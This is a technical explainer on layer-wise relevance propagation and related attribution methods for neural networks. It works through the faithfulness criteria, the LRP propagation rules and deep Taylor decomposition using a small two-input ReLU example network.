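# Layer-wise relevance propagation and contextual decomposition: how they attribute a neural network's output to its inputs, and whether the attributions are faithful

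## What is an attribution, and when is it faithful?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and contextual decomposition (CD) are methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Suppose a network labels a photograph "scooter" or a film review "negative". Both methods calculate how much parts of the photograph or review contributed to that label. The resulting set of numbers is called an attribution, and for images researchers usually draw it as a heatmap. LRP starts with the output's score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every input has a share. CD starts with a chosen input or group of inputs and tracks its contribution forwards through the network, so each run gives one score, for that input or group only.

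Attributions are easier to compute than to check, because nobody has a correct attribution to compare them with. This matters when, for example, a US lender uses a neural network to turn down a loan application. The law requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and those reasons must match the real basis of the decision (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*), so someone has to extract them from the network.

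### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that come out of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number of its own (the bias) and puts the total through an activation function. What comes out is the neuron's activation. In symbols, neuron j has the activation

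a_j = σ(Σ_i a_i · w_ij + b_j),

where the a_i are the activations below, the w_ij are the weights, b_j is the bias and σ is the activation function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the training examples. In a classifier the last layer has one neuron per class, and in a language model one per token (a word or piece of a word). The raw number from such a neuron is a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution usually concerns one logit.

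Without the activation function, the layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and the output would be easy to divide among the inputs because each input's share would be its value times its weight. ReLU makes this harder. Whether a neuron outputs zero depends on all its inputs together, so the effect of one input depends on the others.

The following network is about the smallest that shows the difficulty, and every method in later sections will meet it again:

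h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
f = h1 + h2

The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. At the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the activations are h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, so f = 4. The task is to divide this 4 between x1 and x2. The table also shows what happens when one or both inputs are set to zero.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
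| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Two ways to divide the 4

One simple attribution uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. A small increase in x1 raises h1 and h2 by that same amount, so f rises twice as fast as x1. A small increase in x2 lowers h1 as much as it raises h2, so f doesn't change. The gradient is therefore (2, 0). Multiplying each entry by its input gives the attribution called gradient × input, which here is (4, 0).

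The gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed, and multiplying it by the input gives an estimate of how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with two investments that grow by factors of 1.05 and 10. The gradient (1.05, 10) shows that the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000, which is the relevant figure for explaining where the money came from. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) make the same distinction for images in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. In their photograph of a scooter, the gradient alone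 is large on stretches of empty street because motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score, although the street is hardly what makes it a picture of a scooter.

The other simple attribution is the leave-one-out score, which is how far the output falls when we remove one input. If we remove an input by setting it to zero, the table gives 4 − 1 = 3 for x1 and 4 − 4 = 0 for x2, so the attribution is (3, 0).

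The two methods disagree about x1 because the gradient describes the network only at the point (2, 1), while leave-one-out moves x1 to zero. Once x1 falls below 1, x1 − x2 is negative and h1 no longer contributes to the output. The slope is therefore 2 when x1 is above 1 and 1 when it is below. The average slope is 1.5, so the leave-one-out score is 1.5 × 2 = 3. Ancona and colleagues show that, in general, a leave-one-out score that replaces the input with zero equals the input times the average gradient on the way to zero.

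Leave-one-out scores also fail to add up to the full output of 4. Removing x1 leaves an output of 1, which x2 produces through h2, so x1 scores 3. Removing only x2 changes nothing, so x2 scores 0. The scores add up to only 3 because the last unit of output disappears only when both inputs are removed. The scores can also add up to more than the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the product x1·x2·x3 at the values 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and removing any one factor reduces it to 0, so each factor scores 24 and the scores add up to 72.

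The gradient × input scores added up to the output, 4, because the example is a ReLU network without biases. In such a network, doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that the scores sum to the output for every network that scales in this way. The example network is not linear, so a recent survey, Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is too narrow in saying that the scores sum to the output only for linear functions. A bias can make the sum differ from the output. For example, the single neuron ReLU(x − 1) outputs 1 at x = 2, while gradient × input gives 2.

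However, adding up to the output is only weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. The attributions (2, 2) and (0, 4) also add up to 4, and (0, 4) gives all the credit to an input whose removal doesn't change the output.

Leave-one-out reports something that actually happens when one runs the network, but it needs a separate run for every input. This is slow for an image with many thousands of pixels, whereas gradient × input needs only one forward and one backward pass. Leave-one-out also requires a decision about what "removed" means. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text, but a black pixel may itself be evidence of something, such as a night sky. In the example network, setting x1 to 1 instead of 0 gives an output of 2 and reduces the score of x1 from 3 to 2. Networks trained in the ordinary way have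 no natural blank input, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, train their model on text with masked positions, so its training includes inputs that mean "no information here".

### Faithful is not the same as convincing

The usual way to choose between the attributions (4, 0) and (3, 0) is to prefer the more faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, two qualities that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model".

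An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task with this system because they could use the highlights to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. In their view, the worst case is giving a plausible but unfaithful explanation to a judge who must weigh a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

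A faithful heatmap may also look wrong to people, because the network may be using something people would not use. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, discuss a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit looks good but explains little, because the missing strokes on the left are part of what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Context can also matter, as can statistics of the whole image, which have no particular location.

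Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This also rules out scoring a heatmap against the words or regions that annotators marked as important, because those marks record what the model should have used.

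### What should an attribution agree with?

The phrase "reasoning process" is vague when applied to a neural network's arithmetic, and researchers have given it precise definitions that do not always agree.

The most common reading of faithfulness compares the attribution with the effect of removing inputs. You et al. use leave-one-out scores as the reference in this sense. The attribution (3, 0) matches those scores exactly, but only because they come from removing one input at a time. Suppose each score is meant to predict how far the output falls when its input is removed, and the sum of the scores is meant to predict the fall when both are removed. The actual falls are 3 for x1, 0 for x2 and 4 for the pair. The attribution (4, 0) is wrong only for x1, and (3, 0) is wrong only for the pair. No two scores can match all three falls, and the least-squares fit, (10/3, 1/3), is off by 1/3 on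 each. Ancona et al. prove more generally that none of the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input can't capture how inputs interact.

Even within this reading, one must choose which removals count, and that choice can determine whether an attribution is judged faithful. Shanklin and colleagues examine three common measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after deleting the top-scoring words, where a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, where a small fall is good. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. For any two of these measures, they find cases where the measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They conclude that the general idea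 of faithfulness leaves some choices open, which the purpose of the explanation has to settle, and not that faithfulness is meaningless. That seems right, so a claim that a method "is faithful" is incomplete until one knows which removals the speaker had in mind.

A more demanding reading of faithfulness looks for agreement with the network's internal computation. Both attributions so far give x2 a score of zero, but inside the network x2 lowers h1 by 1 and raises h2 by 1, and the two effects cancel. A score of zero will satisfy someone who cares only about inputs and outputs, but may seem incomplete to someone who wants to know how the network arrived at 4. The two readings would coincide if two models made the same predictions if and only if they used the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption in much of the literature, and they set it out without defending it.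 But two programs can sort a list by different steps and return the same result, and there is no obvious reason why the same shouldn't be true of networks.

The least demanding reading of faithfulness requires only that the attribution depend on the learned weights. A method that returns the input itself, (2, 1) in the example, fails this test. Given a photograph, it would return that photograph as a crisp, persuasive heatmap, and it would do the same for any network, including one with random weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a method whose output stays the same when random numbers replace the weights explains nothing about the model. Sarpong and Commey class this test as necessary but not sufficient, since an attribution can change with the weights and still be wrong.

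Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. The toy network is an example, since its two scores cannot match all three falls in output. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use, rather than expecting a yes or no.

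### The removal test

Large networks have too many subsets of inputs to test them all. The usual shortcut is the removal test, which deletes inputs in order of their scores and measures the output after each deletion. Samek and colleagues developed the test for images. They replaced the highest-scoring region of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, ran the classifier, and repeated this with the next region until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. Plotting the output against the number of deletions gives the most-relevant-first curve, which drops early and steeply if the top-ranked regions matter. The curve is summarized by the area over it, which is the drop from the original output averaged over all steps (including step zero) and over many images. Deleting in the reverse order gives the least-relevant-first curve, which should stay high for as long as possible.

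The example network has only two inputs to delete. If an attribution ranks x1 above x2, deleting the most relevant input first gives outputs of 4, 1 and 0. The falls from the original output are 0, 3 and 4, an average of about 2.33. Deleting the least relevant input first gives outputs of 4, 4 and 0, and the average fall is about 1.33. The average fall is larger when the most relevant input is deleted first, which supports the ranking. An attribution that ranked x2 above x1 would swap the two averages.

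Researchers still use the test routinely. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) runs it in both orders on LRP scores for genes and uses the results to choose each model's LRP propagation rules. Choosing which inputs to delete takes some care. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on models of weather and other Earth systems, exempts one input from deletion because a direct connection copies it to the output, so any ranking that put it first would look faithful.

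A removal test uses only the order of the scores. The attributions (4, 0), (3, 0) and (100, 99) all rank x1 first, so they produce identical curves. The test can therefore support the claim that x1 matters more than x2 in this network, but it cannot determine whether x1's score should be 4 or 3.

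## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute its scores?

LRP starts from the output the network has already computed and traces it back through the activations that produced it. Gradient × input and leave-one-out instead depend on how the output responds when an input changes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

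### Passing the output back

LRP first needs an ordinary forward pass, because it uses every activation in the network. It then gives the chosen output neuron a relevance equal to its output, f(x), and gives all other output neurons zero. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it. Bach et al. call the share that neuron j passes down to neuron i a message, written R_{i←j}. A neuron usually feeds several neurons in the layer above, so it receives several messages, and its relevance is their sum:

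R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}.

LRP repeats this for each layer until it reaches the inputs.

What remains is to choose a propagation rule, which fixes the size of each message. The obvious choice is to divide a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed to it. In the forward pass, neuron i adds z_ij = a_i · w_ij to the total z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j that goes into neuron j's activation function. The basic rule (LRP-0 in later papers) is

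R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

In the example network, the output neuron starts with a relevance of 4. Its total consists of 1 from h1 and 3 from h2, so those neurons receive 1 and 3. The total at h1 was 2 − 1 = 1, so h1 passes 2 to x1 and −1 to x2. The total at h2 was 2 + 1 = 3, so h2 passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. Adding up the messages gives x1 a score of 4 and x2 a score of 0. Gradient × input gives the same scores, but the messages also show that x2 has opposite effects through h1 and h2.

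Propagation can also start from the logit of a class the network did not choose. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest starting from the correct class when the network is wrong, to see which parts of the input supported that class.

### Conservation leaves the answer open

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a requirement rather than by any one propagation rule. The relevance must add up to the same total at every layer:

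f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j (layer l + 1) = Σ_i R_i (layer l) = … = Σ_i R_i (inputs).

This property is called conservation, and it holds whenever the messages leaving each neuron add up to that neuron's relevance. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. In the example, the relevance in each layer adds up to 4: 4 at the output, 1 + 3 in the hidden layer and 4 + 0 at the inputs.

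Many different attributions meet this requirement. Bach and colleagues give the example of a classifier that adds up one term per input, with its output divided among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. The scores add up to the output, but they all have the same sign as the output. If the classifier finds a cat, every pixel counts as evidence for a cat, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems. In the example network, this rule would divide h1's relevance of 1 into 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2, although x2 lowers h1. For the whole network, it gives about 2.67 for x1 and 1.33 for x2, which again add up to 4.

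Bach et al. mention an optional further constraint. When a neuron's relevance and total are both positive, the larger of two positive contributions should never receive the smaller message. This rules out giving all 4 units to x2, since x1 contributes more than x2 to h2. It doesn't rule out the counterexample, because sharing out relevance by absolute size keeps positive contributions in the right order. Conservation and ordering together still allow many ways to assign relevance, and Bach et al. acknowledge that different algorithms with different results are admissible under their definition.

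### Four propagation rules

The basic rule can produce very large messages when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 100 and −99, for a total of 1. The basic rule sends messages of 100 and −99, which are far larger than the relevance being divided. As the total approaches zero, the ratio z_ij / z_j grows without limit. In a ReLU network the messages stay finite because the neuron's activation and relevance shrink along with the total. Ancona and colleagues make this point in terms of gradients. But large scores of opposite sign can still make a heatmap noisy.

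Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_{i←j} = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j,

where sign(z_j) is 1 if z_j is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. This multiplies every message from neuron j by |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε), so neurons with small totals lose the largest share of their relevance. Negative messages keep their sign but shrink along with the positive ones. The lost relevance goes nowhere, and the scores no longer add up to the output. In the example network, ε = 1 at both layers gives (2, 0.2), a sum of only 2.2. The score of x2 is now positive because the ε rule halves the messages from h1, where x2 had a negative effect, but takes only a quarter off those from h2.

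The αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

R_{i←j} = (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_i z_ij⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1.

Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_ij⁻ is the same for negative contributions. The 2015 paper puts a plus sign in front of β and requires α + β = 1, so its α = 2, β = −1 is the same setting as α = 2, β = 1 in later papers. Samek and colleagues recommended this setting in 2016 for its "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". Each denominator sums contributions of only one sign, so opposite contributions cannot cancel. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive contributions share twice the neuron's relevance and the negative ones share the negative of that relevance, regardless of their sizes. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions. In the example network, h1 then passes its whole relevance of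 1 to x1, while h2 still passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2, so the attribution is (3, 1).

This rule conserves relevance only at neurons with both positive and negative contributions, although Bach et al. describe it as a way to stabilize the messages without leaking relevance. The output neuron and h2 in the example have no negative contributions, so the second fraction is 0/0. If we count it as zero, α = 2 doubles the relevance at both neurons, and the final scores are (12, 2), which add up to 14 instead of 4.

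Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview chapter, added the γ rule. It keeps the negative contributions but gives extra weight to the positive ones:

R_{i←j} = a_i · (w_ij + γ · w_ij⁺) / Σ_i a_i · (w_ij + γ · w_ij⁺) · R_j,

where w_ij⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, and a bias, if there is one, joins the sum in the denominator as one more input. With γ = 1, positive weights count double. At h1 the contributions 2 and −1 become 4 and −1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 4/3 and −1/3. At h2 both contributions double and the split stays 2 and 1. The result is about (3.33, 0.67).

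A larger γ also keeps the denominator away from zero. In a ReLU neuron with non-negative inputs and no bias, the positive messages add up to at most (1 + γ)/γ times the neuron's relevance, or twice the relevance when γ = 1. The table compares the rules on the neuron with contributions 100 and −99 and on the example network.

| Rule | Messages for contributions 100 and −99 | Example network (x1, x2) | Sum |
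|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100, −99 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| ε rule, ε = 1 | 50, −49.5 | (2, 0.2) | 2.2 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2, −1 | (12, 2) | 14 |
| αβ rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1, 0 | (3, 1) | 4 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | about 1.98, −0.98 | about (3.33, 0.67) | 4 |

The γ rule is the same as the basic rule at γ = 0, and it approaches the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 as γ grows. In the example, the score of x2 is 2γ/(1 + 2γ), which rises from 0 towards 1. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that γ = 0 typically gives noisy explanations and that larger values bring the scores closer to Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the output when the inputs are added one at a time to a blank input, taken over all possible orders. For the example network, with zero as the blank, the Shapley values are (3.5, 0.5). The γ rule gives exactly these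 scores at γ = 0.5, but raising γ further moves the scores away from the Shapley values.

One can check conservation for a whole layer by writing the rule as a matrix in which each column lists the fractions that one upper neuron passes down. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) calls a method relevance-conserving if every column sums to 1. Under the basic rule, the columns for h1 and h2 are (2, −1) and (2/3, 1/3), which both sum to 1. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) sorts the rules in a similar way. The γ rule conserves relevance, and so does the αβ rule if β = α − 1. With any other β, the αβ rule multiplies the relevance in a layer by a constant, which one could divide out. The ε rule has no such constant because each neuron loses a different fraction of its relevance.

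### Why the basic rule matches gradient × input

The basic rule and gradient × input both gave (4, 0) in the example. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proves that the two agree in every ReLU network, provided that the total z_j includes the bias.

To see why, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times some factor, R_j = a_j · c_j. At the output the relevance is the activation, so the factor is 1. One step of the basic rule then gives

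R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · a_j · c_j.

If ReLU neuron j is active, its activation a_j equals its total z_j, and the two cancel. If it is inactive, a_j is zero and the term vanishes. What remains is

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · c_j, summed over the active neurons j.

So the factor for neuron i is the weighted sum of the factors of the active neurons in the layer above. The chain rule computes gradients in a ReLU network the same way. Both calculations start with 1 at the output, so the factors equal the gradients, and each input's relevance is the input times its gradient. In the example, the factors are 1 and 1 in the hidden layer, 1 + 1 = 2 for x1, and −1 + 1 = 0 for x2.

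A year later, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) summarized the result more broadly. It states that without modifications for numerical stability, the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor. This is accurate for the basic rule and for the ε rule when ε is very small. But the 2015 paper also includes the αβ rule, which began as a stabilizer, and its scores of (3, 1) are not a multiple of the (4, 0) from gradient × input.

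With biases, the basic rule is still equivalent to gradient × input but no longer satisfies conservation. The messages from neuron j to the neurons below add up to R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j), and the rest of R_j goes to the bias. In the earlier example of ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, the basic rule gives x a score of 2, the same as gradient × input, and gives the bias −1. If the bias is left out of the denominator, x receives 2/2 · 1 = 1, which equals the output but not gradient × input. Two programs that offer "LRP" can therefore return different scores for the same neuron. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), a software paper, keeps the bias in the denominator. Bach and colleagues also mention redistributing the bias's share to the inputs.

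The equivalence does not hold for other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues show that when ε is small enough to neglect, the ε rule still equals the input times a modified gradient, which uses the ratio a_j / z_j in place of each activation function's slope. The ratio and the slope are the same for ReLU, but they can differ a lot for tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. When z_j is 2, the slope of tanh is about 0.07, while the ratio is about 0.48, the average slope between 0 and 2. The ratio arguably better describes how the neuron reached its activation.

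The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, is a worse case because its value at zero is 0.5. When the total input is 0.01, the ratio of output to input is about 50, although the slope is only 0.25. When Ancona et al. tried the ε rule on networks with sigmoid and with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is also positive at zero, the relevance was concentrated on a few inputs and the attributions were useless. They suspect that this ratio is the cause. Bach et al. had presented LRP as more general than methods that rely on derivatives, since its formulas do not require smooth activation functions. The formulas do apply to a sigmoid network, but the scores may not be useful. In a ReLU network, any advantage LRP has over gradient × input has to come from a rule other than the basic one.

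### One modified backward pass

Programs usually compute a layer's messages together rather than one by one. The Julia-XAI *Developer Documentation* describes three steps for a single layer: a forward pass through a copy of the layer with modified weights, a division, and a backward pass. Here are the steps for the lower layer of the example network, using the γ rule with γ = 1.

1. Double the positive weights and leave out the ReLU. The new totals are 4 − 1 = 3 at h1 and 4 + 2 = 6 at h2.
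2. Divide each neuron's relevance by its new total, which gives 1/3 at h1 and 3/6 = 1/2 at h2.
3. Send these numbers back through the modified weights. For x1 this gives 2 · 1/3 + 2 · 1/2 = 5/3, and for x2 it gives −1 · 1/3 + 2 · 1/2 = 2/3.
4. Multiply by the inputs. The scores are 2 · 5/3 = 10/3 and 1 · 2/3 = 2/3.

Changing the rule means changing the weights in step 1 or adding a small amount to the totals before step 2. For a small network, a TU Berlin tutorial applies the basic rule at the top layer, the ε rule below it and the γ rule with γ = 0.1 at the bottom. Mixing rules in this way is common. In pooling layers, which only shrink an image representation, all the relevance goes to the largest activation if the layer keeps the maximum, and the ordinary rules for weighted sums apply if it takes an average.

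LRP can reuse the backward pass that frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow provide for computing gradients during training. Ancona and colleagues give a five-line function that replaces the slope of an activation function with its output divided by its input. Running the framework's usual gradient command and multiplying the result by the input then gives the ε-rule scores. The LRP library LXT similarly replaces operations with versions that behave normally in the forward pass and compute relevance in the backward pass, according to its *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*. The method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) propagates relevance along the graph of operations that the framework records for computing gradients.

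LRP is fast because one backward pass scores all the inputs at once. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports that it takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. In the paper's tests on a graphics processor, LRP produced 204 explanations per second for the image network VGG-16. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at points on the way from a blank input to the actual one, produced 5.8 per second with 25 evaluations per image. Occlusion, which is leave-one-out applied to square patches, produced 2.4. For ResNet-50, another image network, the rates were 189 for LRP, 8.7 for integrated gradients and 4.0 for occlusion. Faster hardware has made the absolute numbers obsolete, but occlusion still needs a run for every patch, and integrated gradients needs one for every point on the path. LRP needs a separate backward pass for each output to be explained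 and, unlike occlusion, needs access to the network's weights and activations.

### The evidence in 2015

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on four kinds of image data. Two of the four experiments used an older type of classifier, Bag of Words, instead of a neural network. Bag of Words describes an image by how well its small patches match a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns. Here LRP passes relevance from the vocabulary to the patches, then divides each patch's relevance equally among the pixels it covers.

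For the first experiment, the researchers trained such a classifier to tell whether a small image contained a polygon, with circles as the distraction. At the top layer they instead used an approximation based on derivatives. The heatmap was positive around polygons, slightly negative around circles and near zero elsewhere, although the training labels did not include the shapes' locations. The second experiment used photographs from the Pascal VOC 2009 competition. Faces and hands scored highly for "person", and blue sky seemed to count towards "airplane", while the tails of the planes consistently scored below zero. In one cat picture, wood and plaster with a fur-like texture also received positive scores. Readers have to judge the results of both experiments by looking at the pictures.

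The first neural network experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One set of networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each, some using ReLU and others tanh. The researchers shifted the training digits by up to four pixels so that the networks would have to learn shapes instead of positions, and the longest-trained network reached 99.2% accuracy. They coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1, so blank areas could receive relevance too. For a handwritten 4, the empty space at the top was strong evidence for "4" and evidence against "9", because a stroke there would close the loop.

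The MNIST experiments were also the only ones to measure how changing high-scoring pixels affected the prediction, in an early form of the removal test. The researchers flipped pixels between black and white in 1,011 threes and 983 fours. When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, the prediction for the correct digit collapsed quickly, while flipping pixels with scores near zero had little effect. The same contrast appeared when they averaged over all ten digits. They also computed scores for a wrong class and flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against it. At some stages of the flipping, the network classified the altered threes as eights. For fours altered to look like nines, the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

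These results show that the scores carry information about the network, but they are weaker evidence for LRP than they seem. The flipping test used a ReLU network and the basic rule with the bias in the denominator. A later proof showed that LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in this setting, so the test's heatmaps were gradient × input maps, up to an overall scale. Gradient × input should also predict the effect of flipping a pixel from x to −x well. If the network were linear around the image, the logit would fall by exactly twice the pixel's gradient × input score. Real flips are large enough to switch ReLUs on and off, so the result was not guaranteed, but the test could not have shown an advantage over gradient × input. The paper also concedes a mild bias in its favour because digits are an easy problem that networks and people may solve in similar ways.

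The last experiment applied LRP to a ready-made network, from the software package Caffe, that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition. The researchers made heatmaps with ε = 0.01, ε = 100 and the αβ rule at α = 2, β = −1 in their notation. A rooster's comb and the red spots of a black widow spider scored highly. In a photograph of a tabby cat, the road surface beneath it, which resembled the cat's fur, also scored highly. In another picture, a boldly patterned wallpaper received low scores for "table lamp", which suggests that the heatmaps were not just marking strong edges. The paper also shows two failures, both photographs of toilet paper, where the network hardly recognized the object and the heatmap was uninformative.

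The three settings produced visibly different heatmaps for the same decisions. The small ε produced the finest detail and the most negative scores, and the large ε produced less of both. The αβ heatmaps were mostly positive, but that setting guarantees twice as much positive as negative message at each neuron with contributions of both signs, so their colour is weak evidence of how much counter-evidence the network found. The experiment did not determine which heatmap was right. Bach et al. acknowledge that it was unclear how to judge a heatmap "beyond simple visual assessment", and they offer pixel flipping as a starting point. They also leave open whether there is any mathematical reason for making the messages proportional to the contributions.

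## What justifies the propagation rules, and what do they assume about the network?

The basic rule gives the example network's inputs scores of (4, 0), and the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives them (3, 1). Both attributions add up to the output, so conservation is not enough to choose between them. Montavon, Bach and three colleagues, who had all worked on the original LRP paper, considered its choice of rules mainly heuristic. In search of a firmer basis, they introduced deep Taylor decomposition, which derives propagation rules from Taylor expansions, in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015).

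### Comparing the input with a root

A Taylor expansion estimates a function's value at one point from its value and slopes at another. Keeping only the first-order terms gives

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i,

where the slopes ∂f/∂x_i are those at the second point, x̃. If f(x̃) is zero, x̃ is a root of the function. The output at x is then roughly a sum with one term per input, and these terms can serve as scores.

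Montavon et al. illustrate the idea with a photograph of a building. A good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred, because the two images differ only in the building's pixels, and only pixels that differ can receive relevance. The root serves the same purpose as the blank input in a leave-one-out score.

In the example network, the root nearest to (2, 1) is (0, 0). The slopes between the two points are 2 and 0, so the scores are (4, 0), the same as gradient × input. In large networks, the search for a root is slow and may fail, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. The nearest root may also differ from the image by a tiny perturbation that means nothing to a person.

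### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance R_j of a neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below, finds a root ã of that function, and uses the first-order terms as messages:

R_{i←j} = (a_i − ã_i) · ∂R_j/∂a_i.

In the example, the output's relevance is h1 + h2. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so the only root is h1 = h2 = 0, and the messages are 1 and 3. The relevance of h1 is ReLU(x1 − x2), which has many roots. The useful ones lie on the line x1 = x2, where the neuron is about to switch on.

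Montavon and colleagues search for a root by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights. For h1, they lower x1 and keep x2 at 1, which leads to the root (1, 1). The input differs from this root by (1, 0), and multiplying each difference by its weight, 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, gives the messages (1, 0). Both weights of h2 are positive, so both inputs shrink in proportion until they reach (0, 0), which gives the messages (2, 1) and a total of (3, 1) across h1 and h2.

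In general, the same search shrinks every input with a positive weight by the same fraction, so each of these inputs receives relevance in proportion to its positive contribution and the others receive none. For non-negative inputs, this is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, called the positive-only rule here. If both neurons use (0, 0) as the root instead, the h1 messages are (2, −1) and the total is again (4, 0).

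Other roots give other rules. The table lists four, with the distance from the input to each root of h1.

| Rule | Root for h1 | Distance | Messages from h1 | Messages from h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.37 | (1.33, −0.33) | (2, 1) | (3.33, 0.67) |
| Positive-only | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
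| Squared-weight | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |

The squared-weight rule, which Montavon and colleagues call the w² rule, uses the root nearest to the input. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, so the input values don't affect the division. They recommend it for inputs that can take any value. For pixels, whose values are bounded, they derive the z^B rule, which uses a root within those bounds.

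The positive-only rule does not use the nearest root, even among non-negative points. Montavon and colleagues restrict the search because the nearest root inside a limited domain can be hard to find. They also want scores that are never negative, which, as they acknowledge, amounts to assuming that the network contains no contradictory evidence. h1 violates this assumption, because x2 lowers its activation. The point (2, 2) is also a root of h1, at the same distance from the input as (1, 1). It switches h1 off by raising x2 instead of lowering x1, and using it would give all of h1's relevance to x2.

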